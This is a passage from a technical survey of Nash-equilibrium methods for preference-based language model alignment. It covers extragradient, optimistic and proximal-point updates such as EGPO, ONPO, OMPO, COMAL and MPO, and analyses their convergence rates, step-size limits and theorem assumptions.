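| 0.1 | 27.5%, 28.0%, 44.5% | 52.9% | 0.196 | 470 |
| 0.01 | 35.6%, 27.0%, 37.4% | 50.5% | 0.020 | 46,000 |

Liu and colleagues regard this bias as a serious defect, because they seek a Nash policy for its guarantee of winning at least half the time against any opponent. COMAL and a related method, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), remove the bias by updating the reference policy during training.

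### Why stay near the reference?

The regularised equilibrium may still be the better target. Munos and colleagues introduced the penalty for cases where the preference model is more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, or where the reference is known to be safe. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about PairRM, which is small and may misjudge unfamiliar responses. If a preference model is inaccurate, its Nash policy is not guaranteed to win at least half the time when people judge the responses. If the estimated win rates are wrong by up to three percentage points, some opponent may beat that policy 53% of the time, a shortfall as large as the one the penalty causes at $\beta=0.1$.

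Regularisation can also make an equilibrium easier to learn from limited data. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies players who learn an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games. With KL regularisation alone, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, provided that the data adequately cover what happens when one player departs from equilibrium. Self-play with mirror descent attains the same statistical rate in its last iterate, plus an optimisation error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. The error is the distance from the regularised equilibrium, so the result does not show that people would prefer that equilibrium. The paper leaves the extension to language models for future work.

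These arguments justify some penalty, but not necessarily the amount required for stable training. How far the policy may move should depend on the accuracy of the preference model and the quality of the reference policy, but the damping that mirror descent requires depends on the strength of the cycles and the step size. In the three-response game with $\eta=1$, training would diverge if a developer trusted the preference model enough to choose $\beta=0.01$. Mirror descent would then require smaller steps and many more updates. A different update rule, such as the extragradient step in EGPO, might avoid this by damping the rotation itself.

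## Extragradient and optimistic two-step updates

Mirror descent spirals outward in a cyclic game because each update uses win rates against the current policy. Those win rates are slightly out of date once the policy moves, and in a cycle the error always pushes the policy away from the centre. Korpelevich's extragradient method, published in 1976, is a remedy for problems of this kind. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the starting point.

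In a preference game the gradient is the list of win rates against the current policy. Without a KL penalty, one update therefore has these two stages:

$$\pi_{t+\frac12,i}\propto\pi_{t,i}\exp\big(\eta\,(P\pi_t)_i\big),\qquad \pi_{t+1,i}\propto\pi_{t,i}\exp\big(\eta\,(P\pi_{t+\frac12})_i\big).$$

Both stages start from $\pi_t$, and the trial policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$ serves only as an opponent.

Suppose, as before, that the policy in the three-response game gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, and let $\eta = 1$. The trial step is the ordinary mirror descent update, which gives 40.0%, 28.8% and 31.2%. A wins 49% of comparisons against this trial policy, down from 50% against the original, because C beats A and has become more common. Applying the new win rates to the original policy gives 39.6%, 29.0% and 31.4%. A has started to fall toward one third, whereas the ordinary update left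 it at 40%.

### The algebra for the three-response game

Let the policy differ from uniform by a small vector $\delta$, and let $R\delta = \frac{\eta}{3}A\delta$ be the change that a plain update makes. $R$ turns a deviation through a right angle and multiplies its length by $q = \eta a/\sqrt3$, so applying it twice gives $-q^2\delta$. The trial deviation is $\delta + R\delta$, and the second stage produces

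$$\delta' = \delta + R(\delta + R\delta) = (1-q^2)\,\delta + R\delta.$$

The two parts are perpendicular, so the squared growth factor is $(1-q^2)^2 + q^2 = 1 - q^2 + q^4$, compared with $1+q^2$ for the plain update. With $a = 0.4$ and $\eta = 1$, $q^2$ is 0.053, and deviations shrink by 2.6% per update instead of growing by 2.6% as they do under the plain update. The difference comes from the term $-q^2\delta$, which points directly toward the uniform policy.

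Extragradient updates shrink deviations at every step size below $\sqrt3/a$, which is 4.33 in this game. Reducing a deviation to a hundredth of its size takes about 178 updates with $\eta=1$ and 32 with the best step size, 3.06. The updates use no KL penalty, so the policy approaches the Nash policy itself.

### Reusing the previous win rates

An extragradient update needs win rates against two policies, which means two rounds of comparisons. Optimistic updates save one of them by reusing the win rates from the previous update. With $r_t = P\pi_t$, the update is

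$$\pi_{t+1,i}\propto\pi_{t,i}\exp\big(\eta\,(2r_t - r_{t-1})_i\big).$$

The vector $2r_t - r_{t-1}$ is the latest win rates plus their latest change, so it is a straight-line forecast of the next win rates.

In the three-response game, deviations now follow $\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + R(2\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})$. For $q$ up to one half, the squared factor by which they shrink per update in the long run is $\frac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4q^2}\big)$. With $\eta=1$ this squared factor is 0.943, so deviations shrink by 2.9% per update, slightly faster than with the extragradient method and with half as many measurements. The drawback is a smaller maximum step size, $1/a = 2.5$ instead of 4.33.

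Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combined both kinds of update with a regularised game. They started from an ideal update that would use win rates against the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$. This update can't be computed directly because it depends on its own result, but a trial step or a forecast can stand in for $\pi_{t+1}$, which makes both methods approximate proximal steps. They apply the look-ahead only to the win rates. The pull toward the reference policy is the same in both stages, which keeps the formulas simple.

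The table gives the long-run change in a small deviation per update in the three-response game with $\eta=1$:

| Update | Measurements per update | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1 | +2.6% | +1.7% | −7.1% |
| Extragradient | 2 | −2.6% | −3.6% | −12.8% |
| Optimistic | 1 | −2.9% | −3.9% | −13.2% |

In simulations by Cen and colleagues with random 100-by-100 payoff matrices, the error curves of the two methods overlapped almost completely.

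Cen and colleagues proved that, with the penalty, both methods have linear last-iterate convergence, without assuming that the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Earlier last-iterate results for optimistic multiplicative updates without the penalty need that assumption, and their rates can be very slow when there are many responses. Cen and colleagues also bounded the largest error in any response's log-probability, which rules out the unlimited drift that DPO allows on a fixed dataset.

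### EGPO

EGPO adapts the extragradient version to preference games. The two players are symmetric, so one policy is enough. Let $z$ be the vector of logits, $z_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy, and $\xi$ the error in the measured win rates. Each update computes

$$z_{t+\frac12} = (1-\eta\beta)\,z_t + \eta\beta\,z_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,\big(P\pi_t + \xi_t\big),$$

$$z_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,z_t + \eta\beta\,z_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,\big(P\pi_{t+\frac12} + \xi_{t+\frac12}\big).$$

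The first line is regularised mirror descent. The second repeats it from the same starting point with the trial policy as the opponent.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the errors average zero, are independent across responses and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance of order $\sigma^2$. Let $|\mathcal Y|$ be the number of possible responses. If $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2|\mathcal Y| + 1)$, then

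$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_T) \;\le\; (1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0) + \frac{4\sigma^2\log(3|\mathcal Y|)}{\beta}.$$

The first term gives linear convergence of the final policy to the regularised equilibrium. The second is a noise floor that further training does not lower, though it disappears when the win rates are exact.

### The limit on the step size

With 1,000 possible responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem permits a step size of at most 0.0005. Each update then multiplies the initial KL term by 0.99995, so halving it takes about 14,000 updates. This is a worst-case guarantee, and training may take fewer updates in practice. In the three-response game, a step size of 1 works well even though the limit at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.14. For a language model, the limit is too small to be useful, because a vocabulary of 100,000 gives $10^{500}$ possible responses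 of 100 tokens.

The dependence on $|\mathcal Y|$ comes from one loose inequality. The proof has to bound $u^{\top}Pv$, where $u$ and $v$ are differences between policies. Zhou and colleagues use the largest row sum of $P$, which can approach $|\mathcal Y|$, but the largest entry is enough and is at most 1. Subtracting one half from every entry of $P$ shifts all win rates equally and leaves the policy unchanged, so the bound on the largest entry can be lowered to one half.

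Cen and colleagues limit the step size to $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2\|A\|_\infty)$, where $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of the payoff matrix. For a shifted preference matrix, $\eta = 1/(\beta+1)$ is always permitted. They assume exact win rates and a uniform reference, but a different reference adds the same term to both stages, and that term cancels when the proof compares them. With $\eta = 1/(\beta+1)$ and $\beta=0.1$, eight updates are enough to halve the KL term, whatever the number of responses.

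Here is how many updates each theorem requires to guarantee a hundredfold cut in the KL divergence with exact win rates:

| $\beta$ | Mirror descent, rule in *COMAL* | EGPO, own limit, 1,000 responses | EGPO with $\eta=1/(\beta+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9,200 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 92,000 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 920,000 | 463 |

When the penalty is weak, the extragradient method needs far fewer measurements than mirror descent, even if the last column is doubled to count both measurements. Its total grows as $1/\beta$, while that of mirror descent grows as $1/\beta^2$. Zhou and colleagues' comparison lists mirror descent as having only an average-policy guarantee, but the rule in *COMAL* gives mirror descent linear last-iterate convergence too, provided that the steps are small. The look-ahead therefore mainly adds speed at small $\beta$.

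Their simulations with exact tabular policies fit this reading. EGPO's duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. EGPO's lead was largest at $\beta=0.01$, and mirror descent did about as well at higher values. Nash-MD levelled off at a positive gap, as its theory predicts for a constant step size.

### An approximate Nash policy of the original game

EGPO converges to the regularised equilibrium, so like mirror descent it inherits the bias of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues remove most of that bias by choosing a small $\beta$. If the starting policy and the reference are both uniform, win rates are exact and

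$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{4\log|\mathcal Y|},$$

then the final policy has a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in the original game after a number of updates of order $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. Half of $\varepsilon$ covers the bias, because the two KL terms can change the gap by at most $2\beta\log|\mathcal Y|$. The other half covers the remaining distance from the regularised equilibrium.

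Suppose there are 1,000 responses and we want no opponent to win more than 53% of the time, which means a gap of 0.06. The formula gives $\beta = 0.0022$. The guarantee then takes effect after about 24 million updates with EGPO's constants, or about 5,300 with those of Cen and colleagues.

The uniform reference matters because under any other reference, $\log|\mathcal Y|$ becomes the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability. A fine-tuned language model assigns extremely low probabilities to most strings of tokens, so this logarithm is very large and $\beta$ would have to be correspondingly small. A developer must also choose $\varepsilon$ in advance, since further training with the same $\beta$ does not bring the policy any closer to the Nash policy. Cen and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the regularisation instead.

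### A gradient step in place of an inner loop

INPO and SPPO define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss. In practice, training takes a limited number of gradient steps on that loss and stops, and the theorems usually ignore the resulting error, which can accumulate from round to round. Zhou and colleagues avoid this inner optimisation by showing that each stage of EGPO is a single gradient step on an online version of the IPO loss:

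$$\mathcal L(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - \frac{\Pr(y\succ\mu)-\Pr(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ come from a uniform distribution over all responses, and $\mu$ is the opponent, which training treats as a constant. For a tabular policy, the gradient with respect to the logits is

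$$\frac{4}{|\mathcal Y|}\left(z - z_{\text{ref}} - \frac{P\mu}{\beta}\right),$$

plus a constant that doesn't affect the policy. A step with learning rate $\eta\beta|\mathcal Y|/4$ therefore gives exactly $(1-\eta\beta)z + \eta\beta z_{\text{ref}} + \eta P\mu$. The first stage takes this step with $\mu=\pi_t$. The second returns to the logits $z_t$ and takes it again with $\mu=\pi_{t+1/2}$.

One can draw a third response $y''$ from $\mu$, compare it with both $y$ and $y'$, and use the two outcomes instead of computing $\Pr(y\succ\mu)$ exactly. The gradient is linear in these outcomes, so it is correct on average. Mirror descent and Nash-MD can use the same construction with a different opponent. The exact equivalence requires a tabular policy and uniform sampling, and neither condition holds for networks.

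Sampling can also bring back the dependence on $|\mathcal Y|$. Starting from the reference policy, one sampled triple moves two logits in opposite directions by up to $\eta|\mathcal Y|/2$ each. With 1,000 responses, this maximum change is 0.25 at EGPO's limit on $\eta$ but about 450 at $\eta = 0.9$, so large steps require averaging over a very large batch. The noise theorem assumes that errors are independent across responses, but these sampling errors are not, because a rise in one logit comes with an equal fall in the other.

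### ONPO

Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) comes from several of the researchers behind INPO. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, dropped the KL penalty from the game and kept two sequences of policies. In round $t$, the policy $\pi_t$ writes responses and a preference model compares them. An auxiliary policy then moves according to the measured win rates,

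$$\pi'_{t+1,i}\propto\pi'_{t,i}\exp(\eta\,r_{t,i}),$$

and the next policy repeats the move from there, using the same win rates as its forecast:

$$\pi_{t+1,i}\propto\pi'_{t+1,i}\exp(\eta\,r_{t,i}).$$

Eliminating the auxiliary policy recovers the update with $2r_t - r_{t-1}$. Each round needs only one set of comparisons but trains two models on it, each by minimising a squared loss like the one in INPO.

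The theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy by $4\sqrt D/T$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. The corresponding bound for plain mirror descent is $4\sqrt D/\sqrt T$. Both bounds cover only the average policy, but the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues implement returns the last one. The earlier calculation suggests that the last policy converges in the three-response game, at least from a nearby starting point, but their theorem does not prove this.

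The constant also appears to be wrong when $D$ is large. Suppose that one of 1,000 responses always beats the others, which tie among themselves. Starting from a uniform policy, $D = \log 1000 \approx 6.9$, and the theorem sets $\eta = 1/2$. The best response's win rate is always 0.5 higher than any other's, so its log-odds rise by 0.25 per update and it takes about 28 updates to reach a probability of one half. After 100 updates the average policy has a gap of about 0.27, which is above the stated bound of 0.105. A bound of $4D/T$ would fit this example and keep the $1/T$ rate.

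Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty because it adds a term to their proof that the usual cancellation does not remove. They argue that the game doesn't need a penalty, since each update already stays close to the previous policy. That argument is weak, because small updates can add up, as they do in iterative IPO. The problem with the leftover term is also specific to their proof, since the optimistic method of Cen and colleagues handles a regularised game by leaving the penalty out of the forecast.

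ONPO beat INPO on AlpacaEval 2, scoring 42.8% against 35.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 48.6% against 44.2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On Arena-Hard, ONPO did slightly worse with the Llama model (36.4% against 37.0%). It's hard to attribute the gains to faster convergence, because ONPO both adds the forecast and drops the penalty, and the tests measure win rates against a fixed opponent instead of the duality gap. The experiments also used step sizes between 67 and 200, while the theorem allows at most one half. With exact updates and $\eta = 200$, a symmetric three-way cycle with majorities above 50.5% would make the policy diverge.

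### OMPO

Conversations often last several turns, and an early answer influences which questions come next. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends optimistic updates to multi-turn conversations with optimistic multi-step preference optimisation (OMPO). Two policies hold separate conversations from the same opening prompt, a preference model compares the conversations at every turn, and each policy's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities over $H$ turns.

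This payoff is a complicated function of the policies, because a change in the first answer changes the situations in which later answers matter. Wu and colleagues therefore work with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the conversation has reached state $s$ at turn $h$ and that the model then gives answer $a$. For a given opening prompt, the total payoff is linear in each player's occupancy measure, as it is in the probabilities of a single-turn game. The optimistic update then carries over:

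$$d^{\,t+1} = \arg\max_d\; \eta\,\big\langle d,\; 2r_t - r_{t-1}\big\rangle - \mathbb D(d, d^{\,t}),$$

where $r_t$ holds the win probabilities against the current policy and $\mathbb D$ measures distance between occupancy measures.

To reach a policy that no opponent can exploit by more than $\varepsilon$, OMPO needs at most

$$\frac{10\,H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy probability under the reference policy. The version without optimism needs $16H^4\log(1/\pi_{\min})/\varepsilon^2$, with $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any answer. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The advantage in $H$ is smaller than it looks, because occupancy probabilities are products over turns and $\log(1/d_{\min})$ itself grows with the length of the conversation. Wu et al. (2026)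 state the same $1/\varepsilon$ dependence in the journal version.

This guarantee also concerns an average, here of the occupancy measures. One can recover a single policy from that average, but at each point in a conversation the policy weights every past model by how likely that model was to have produced the conversation so far, so a developer would still have to store and run every past model.

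In ten random grid worlds with exact payoffs, Wu and colleagues found that OMPO reached very low exploitability after 100 updates, while the version without optimism needed 2,000. With a Mistral 7B model on multi-turn conversations, the two versions scored almost the same after three rounds. OMPO scored 6.78 out of 10 and the other version 6.73, up from 6.22 before training. Both versions perform the same first round, so optimism could affect only the last two. In the same test, iterative DPO rose to 6.36 after one round, then fell to 5.39 after three.

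### Sampled responses and uncertain preferences

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies a similar two-step update without training a model. The method samples $N$ responses to a prompt from the reference policy, compares them using on the order of $N^2$ queries to a preference model, and runs mirror descent on the resulting table. Solving the table exactly as a linear programme would take time that grows as $N^{3.5}$, whereas the number of mirror descent updates grows only with $\log N$. The theorem applies directly to the algorithm because the policy over the samples is stored as a table rather than approximated by a network. The bound on the gap still depends on the preference model's accuracy and on how well the samples cover good responses.

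*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an optimistic method for when the preference matrix is uncertain. It has four players: the policy being trained, a competing policy, a player that chooses the least favourable preference matrix, and a player that sets a penalty on how far that matrix departs from the estimated one. All four update with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the player's current gradient.

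The guarantee again applies to the average policy. The duality gap of this four-player game falls as $1/T$ if preference probabilities must stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. For the original robust objective, that distance has to shrink and the rate becomes $1/\sqrt T$. In general, a leftover error also remains, which can reach or exceed $\rho/(4\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the permitted departure from the estimated matrix. In one of the paper's experiments, $\rho=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, so $\rho/(4\beta)$ equals 1 and the bound gives no information about a win rate.

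The experiment is more encouraging. Ahmed and colleagues built three-response cycles in which one majority was so slim that a small error could reverse it. Ordinary training ended about 0.032 below the best achievable worst-case value, and robust training came within 0.0014 of it. They trained the robust policy with a variant that their theorem doesn't cover, and state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

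### Noise from a limited number of comparisons

Suppose that EGPO estimates each response's win rate from $n$ comparisons, so that $\sigma^2 = 1/(4n)$. The noise floor is then $\log(3|\mathcal Y|)/(\beta n)$. With 1,000 responses and $\beta=0.1$, the floor is $80/n$, and bringing it below 0.01 takes about 8,000 comparisons per response at each stage, or 16 million per update. With fewer than 12 comparisons per response, the floor exceeds the largest possible KL divergence when training starts from a uniform policy.

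These figures are also worst cases. In the three-response game with $\beta=0.1$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.14$, the stated floor is 0.22, but a calculation for small deviations gives an average KL divergence of about 0.0006. Independent errors partly cancel over many small steps, but the stated floor does not reflect this because it does not depend on $\eta$. In the proof, the noise multiplies the difference between the trial policy and the next policy, which shrinks with the step size. Accounting for this gives a floor of $8\eta\sigma^2\log(3|\mathcal Y|)/\beta$. Halving the step size then halves the floor but roughly doubles the number of updates.

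EGPO's noise model still provides an estimate for every response at every update. Learning is harder when each round shows only the outcome of one sampled comparison. If each player sees its own response and the result, but not the opponent's response, the average policy's gap can fall as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the last policy's gap cannot fall this fast. This is because the responses in use all win about half the time near a mixed equilibrium, so the outcomes give little information about which way to move the policy. In the three-response game, a deviation of 0.01 changes the win rates by less than 0.007, and detecting a difference of that size takes thousands of comparisons.

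The first last-iterate guarantees in this setting, from 2023, were $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability. Two later methods reached $t^{-1/4}$, but one relied on coordination between the players, and the other guaranteed a good policy only near a number of rounds fixed in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) addresses these shortcomings with a penalty that becomes infinite as any response's probability approaches zero.

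Preference training is an easier case, because the trainer chooses both responses and knows what they were. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this information restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for the last policy. Up to the dependence on the number of responses and logarithmic factors, the best possible rates are:

| Feedback in each round | Guarantee | Best rate | Extra rounds for a tenfold smaller gap |
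|---|---|---|---|
| Own response and outcome | Average policy | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
| Own response and outcome | Last policy, in expectation | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Own response and outcome | Last policy, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| Both responses and outcome | Last policy, with high probability | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |

Knowing both responses lets the learner estimate each entry of the preference matrix separately. A few dozen comparisons of A with B are enough to show that A usually wins, however close the current policy is to equilibrium. The learner must still sample poor responses, because a policy's weakness may appear only against an opponent that is weak against others. Mixing some uniform sampling into the best estimated policy gives only a $t^{-1/4}$ guarantee.

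The method of Hait and colleagues holds the policy fixed for a period instead of using a two-step update. It then estimates the matrix from the outcomes, solves the estimated game with the same kind of penalty against zero probabilities, and doubles the length of the next period, so the policy changes only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds. The guarantee assumes a finite set of responses that recur. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so a trainer would need a preference model that generalises across similar answers, and the theorem does not cover that model's errors.

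## Proximal-point methods and moving reference policies

Extragradient and optimistic updates both approximate a proximal-point step, which uses win rates against the new policy itself:

$$\pi_{t+1,i}\propto\pi_{t,i}\exp\big(\eta\,(P\pi_{t+1})_i\big).$$

The formula has the same form as the equilibrium condition of the regularised game, so the new policy is the equilibrium of a preference game in which each player incurs a KL penalty, with weight $1/\eta$, for diverging from the current policy $\pi_t$. The proximal-point method goes back to Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976.

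### The exact step in the three-response game

As before, let $R$ turn a small deviation through a right angle and multiply its length by $q=\eta a/\sqrt3$. The proximal step gives $\delta'=\delta+R\delta'$, or $\delta'-R\delta'=\delta$. The two parts on the left are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras each step multiplies the length of a deviation by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2a^2/3}}.$$

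This factor is below 1 for every step size. With $a=0.4$ and $\eta=1$ it equals 0.97436, while the extragradient factor is 0.97443. Starting from 40%, 30% and 30%, the exact step gives 39.7%, 29.0% and 31.3%, each within about 0.1 percentage points of the extragradient result.

An extragradient update is close to a proximal one because it consists of the first two rounds of an iterative method for solving the proximal equation. The first round takes $\pi_t$ as the opponent and computes the resulting policy. Each later round uses the previous round's policy as the opponent, but still starts the update from $\pi_t$. One round is mirror descent, and two rounds are an extragradient update. For small deviations, two rounds give $\delta+R\delta+R^2\delta$, the first three terms of the series for the exact answer. The squared extragradient factor is $1+q^6$ times the squared exact factor, and $q^6$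 is only 0.00015 here. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues also describe Mirror-Prox, the general form of the extragradient method, as two best-response steps that approximate a proximal step.

For any preference matrix, each further round multiplies the largest error in the logits by at most $\eta/2$, so this procedure always converges when $\eta<2$. At larger step sizes, the exact step remains stable but becomes harder to compute. With $\eta=10$, the exact step would reduce a deviation in the three-response game to 40% of its size, whereas an extragradient update would multiply it by 4.9.

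### Old opponents and new opponents

Iterative IPO is unstable in cyclic games when its reference follows the latest policy. The convergent meta alignment algorithm (COMAL) also replaces its reference with each new policy, but it converges. They differ in the opponent used to compute win rates. Each round of iterative IPO finds the best policy against the old one, while COMAL solves the regularised game before replacing the reference, so its new policy is a best response to itself.

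The effect is easy to see in the distance from a Nash policy $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms of the proximal update and averaging over $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)-\eta\big[V(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1})-\tfrac12\big].$$

The same calculation for mirror descent gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1})-\eta\big[V(\pi^*,\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big].$$

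The brackets are never negative, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time. In the three-response game they are always zero, because the uniform policy ties with every opponent. Only the term for how far the policy moved remains, which brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ in a proximal step and takes it further away in a mirror descent step. For small deviations, the growth factors are $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$ for the proximal step and $\sqrt{1+q^2}$ for the mirror descent step, which are exact reciprocals.

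### COMAL

COMAL starts with the initial policy as its reference. It solves the regularised game with KL weight $\beta$, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats, so each round is a proximal-point step with $\eta=1/\beta$. Liu and colleagues solve the inner game with regularised mirror descent, which they implement with INPO for language models.

Moving the reference removes the bias of the KL penalty. A response can beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time only if that equilibrium differs from the reference, and once the reference stops moving, the two are the same. In the less symmetric game from the section on regularisation, with $\beta=0.1$ and exact inner solutions, the best opponent wins 52.9% of the time after the first round, the same as with a fixed reference, and 52.5%, 50.7%, 50.6% and 50.1% after the next four. Under the step-size rule that Liu and colleagues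 proved, five rounds take about 2,350 updates if each round cuts the inner KL divergence a hundredfold. A fixed reference with $\beta=0.01$ needs about twenty times as many updates for a slightly worse result.

Liu and colleagues ran COMAL on this game for 200 rounds of 25 inner updates each, with $\beta=0.1$ and an inner step size of 0.3. The equilibrium gap fell by about ten orders of magnitude. A calculation for small deviations predicts a similar fall, because each round multiplies a deviation by about 0.88.

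They prove that, for any $\beta>0$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$ never increases and the policy itself converges to a Nash policy. The theorem assumes that each inner problem is solved exactly and that some Nash policy has the same support as the initial policy, meaning that both give positive probability to exactly the same responses. It gives no convergence rate in the number of rounds.

This assumption is quite strong for a language model, although Liu and colleagues call it mild and consider it much weaker than the bounded log-ratios that INPO's theorem requires. A softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, so the Nash policy would have to do the same. But every response to which a Nash policy gives some probability must win exactly half the time against that policy, since otherwise the policy would do better without it. A single nonsensical answer that usually loses therefore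 violates the assumption.

COMAL may still work when the assumption of equal supports fails. The KL divergence from a Nash policy cannot increase as long as the initial policy can produce every response that the Nash policy can. In the earlier example with a 60% majority for one of two responses, the Nash policy gives only that response, so the supports differ, but COMAL still converges to the Nash policy.

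### Stopping the inner training early

In practice, training never solves the inner game exactly. If each inner game gets only one update, COMAL reduces to plain mirror descent, because inner training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty has no gradient. COMAL therefore becomes unstable if it refreshes its reference too soon.

In the three-response game, one can calculate how many inner updates are enough. The table uses the settings of the published run, an inner step size of 0.3 and $\beta=0.1$:

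| Inner updates per refresh | Change in a small deviation per refresh |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2% |
| 5 | +0.8% |
| 10 | +0.03% |
| 25 | −15% |
| 50 | −63% |
| Exact solution | −60% |

The policy spirals away from the Nash policy with ten or fewer inner updates between refreshes of the reference policy, and towards it with eleven or more. Fifty updates do slightly better than solving the inner problem exactly, because the inner policy circles its own equilibrium and happens to stop on the side nearer the Nash policy. Refreshing less often can also save computation. Reducing a deviation to a hundredth of its size takes about 700 updates in total with 25 per refresh, but about 230 with 50.

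Liu and colleagues also proved that COMAL converges with approximate inner solutions if the KL divergence between the exact and approximate solutions in round $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t^4$. The errors then add up to a finite total, so they do not prevent convergence. Since the inner solver converges linearly, the number of inner updates needs to grow only as $\log t$.

However, the constant is extremely small. In the three-response game, starting from 40%, 30% and 30%, the permitted error in the first round is about $3\times10^{-17}$. At the proved rate, reaching it would take more than 3,000 inner updates, whereas the calculation above shows that 25 are enough near equilibrium. With 1,000 equally likely responses, the permitted error would have about six million zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that exact solutions are unnecessary, but it doesn't help a developer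 decide when to refresh the reference policy.

In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues refreshed the reference after every six INPO iterations, which together made one pass over the prompts. They set the product of step size and KL weight to 1/3. If each iteration reached its exact optimum and the cycles were weak, six iterations would remove about 91% of the distance to the inner equilibrium. In an earlier version, they refreshed the reference once INPO stopped improving, which took two passes.

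### Magnetic preference optimisation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, developed a closely related method, MPO. They call the reference policy a magnet, because it attracts the policy during training. With a fixed magnet, one update is

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\sum_i\pi_i(P\pi_k)_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k).$$

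This is regularised mirror descent with a step size of $\eta/(1+\eta\beta)$. A theorem by Sokota and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues apply, guarantees that each update divides the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least $1+\eta\beta$, provided that $\eta\le\beta/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast win rates can change with the policy. In a preference game $L=\frac12$ is enough, so $\eta$ can be as large as $4\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=4\beta$, reducing the divergence a hundredfold takes at most 118 updates, about a quarter of the number under the rule for COMAL.

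MPO then moves the magnet to the equilibrium it has just found and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues proved that each exact equilibrium is strictly closer to the set of Nash policies than the previous one, unless the previous one was already a Nash policy. They conclude that the sequence converges to a Nash policy of the original game. They do not assume that a Nash policy gives every response positive probability, but their proof has a gap where this assumption would matter. The proof requires the distance to shrink even for policies that give some responses zero probability, but such a policy can remain unchanged even when a response it excludes would beat it.

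The fast linear rate applies only while the magnet is fixed. For the sequence of magnets, Wang and colleagues state that the duality gap falls as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ refreshes, even when the inner problems are solved only approximately. That theorem assumes a smooth measure of distance, and its proof uses squared Euclidean distance. The method they recommend uses the KL divergence, which is not smooth near zero probabilities, so the rate does not carry over directly.

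Another theorem covers refreshing the magnet every $T_k$ updates without checking whether the inner game is solved. The theorem is stated without a minimum $T_k$, but its proof takes $T_k$ to infinity. Some minimum is necessary, because MPO with $T_k=1$ is plain mirror descent and diverges in the three-response game.

The practical algorithm also uses a different opponent from the one in the theory. It compares a response from the current policy with one from the magnet, and replaces both the opponent and the reference at each refresh. This saves memory, but the policy trains against an old opponent throughout each stage. If every stage reached its optimum, practical MPO would be iterative IPO with update strength $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, one of the settings that Wang and colleagues used, deviations in the three-response game would grow by 53% per refresh. Stopping each stage early limits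 the growth but doesn't make the update proximal.

### When refreshing the reference helps

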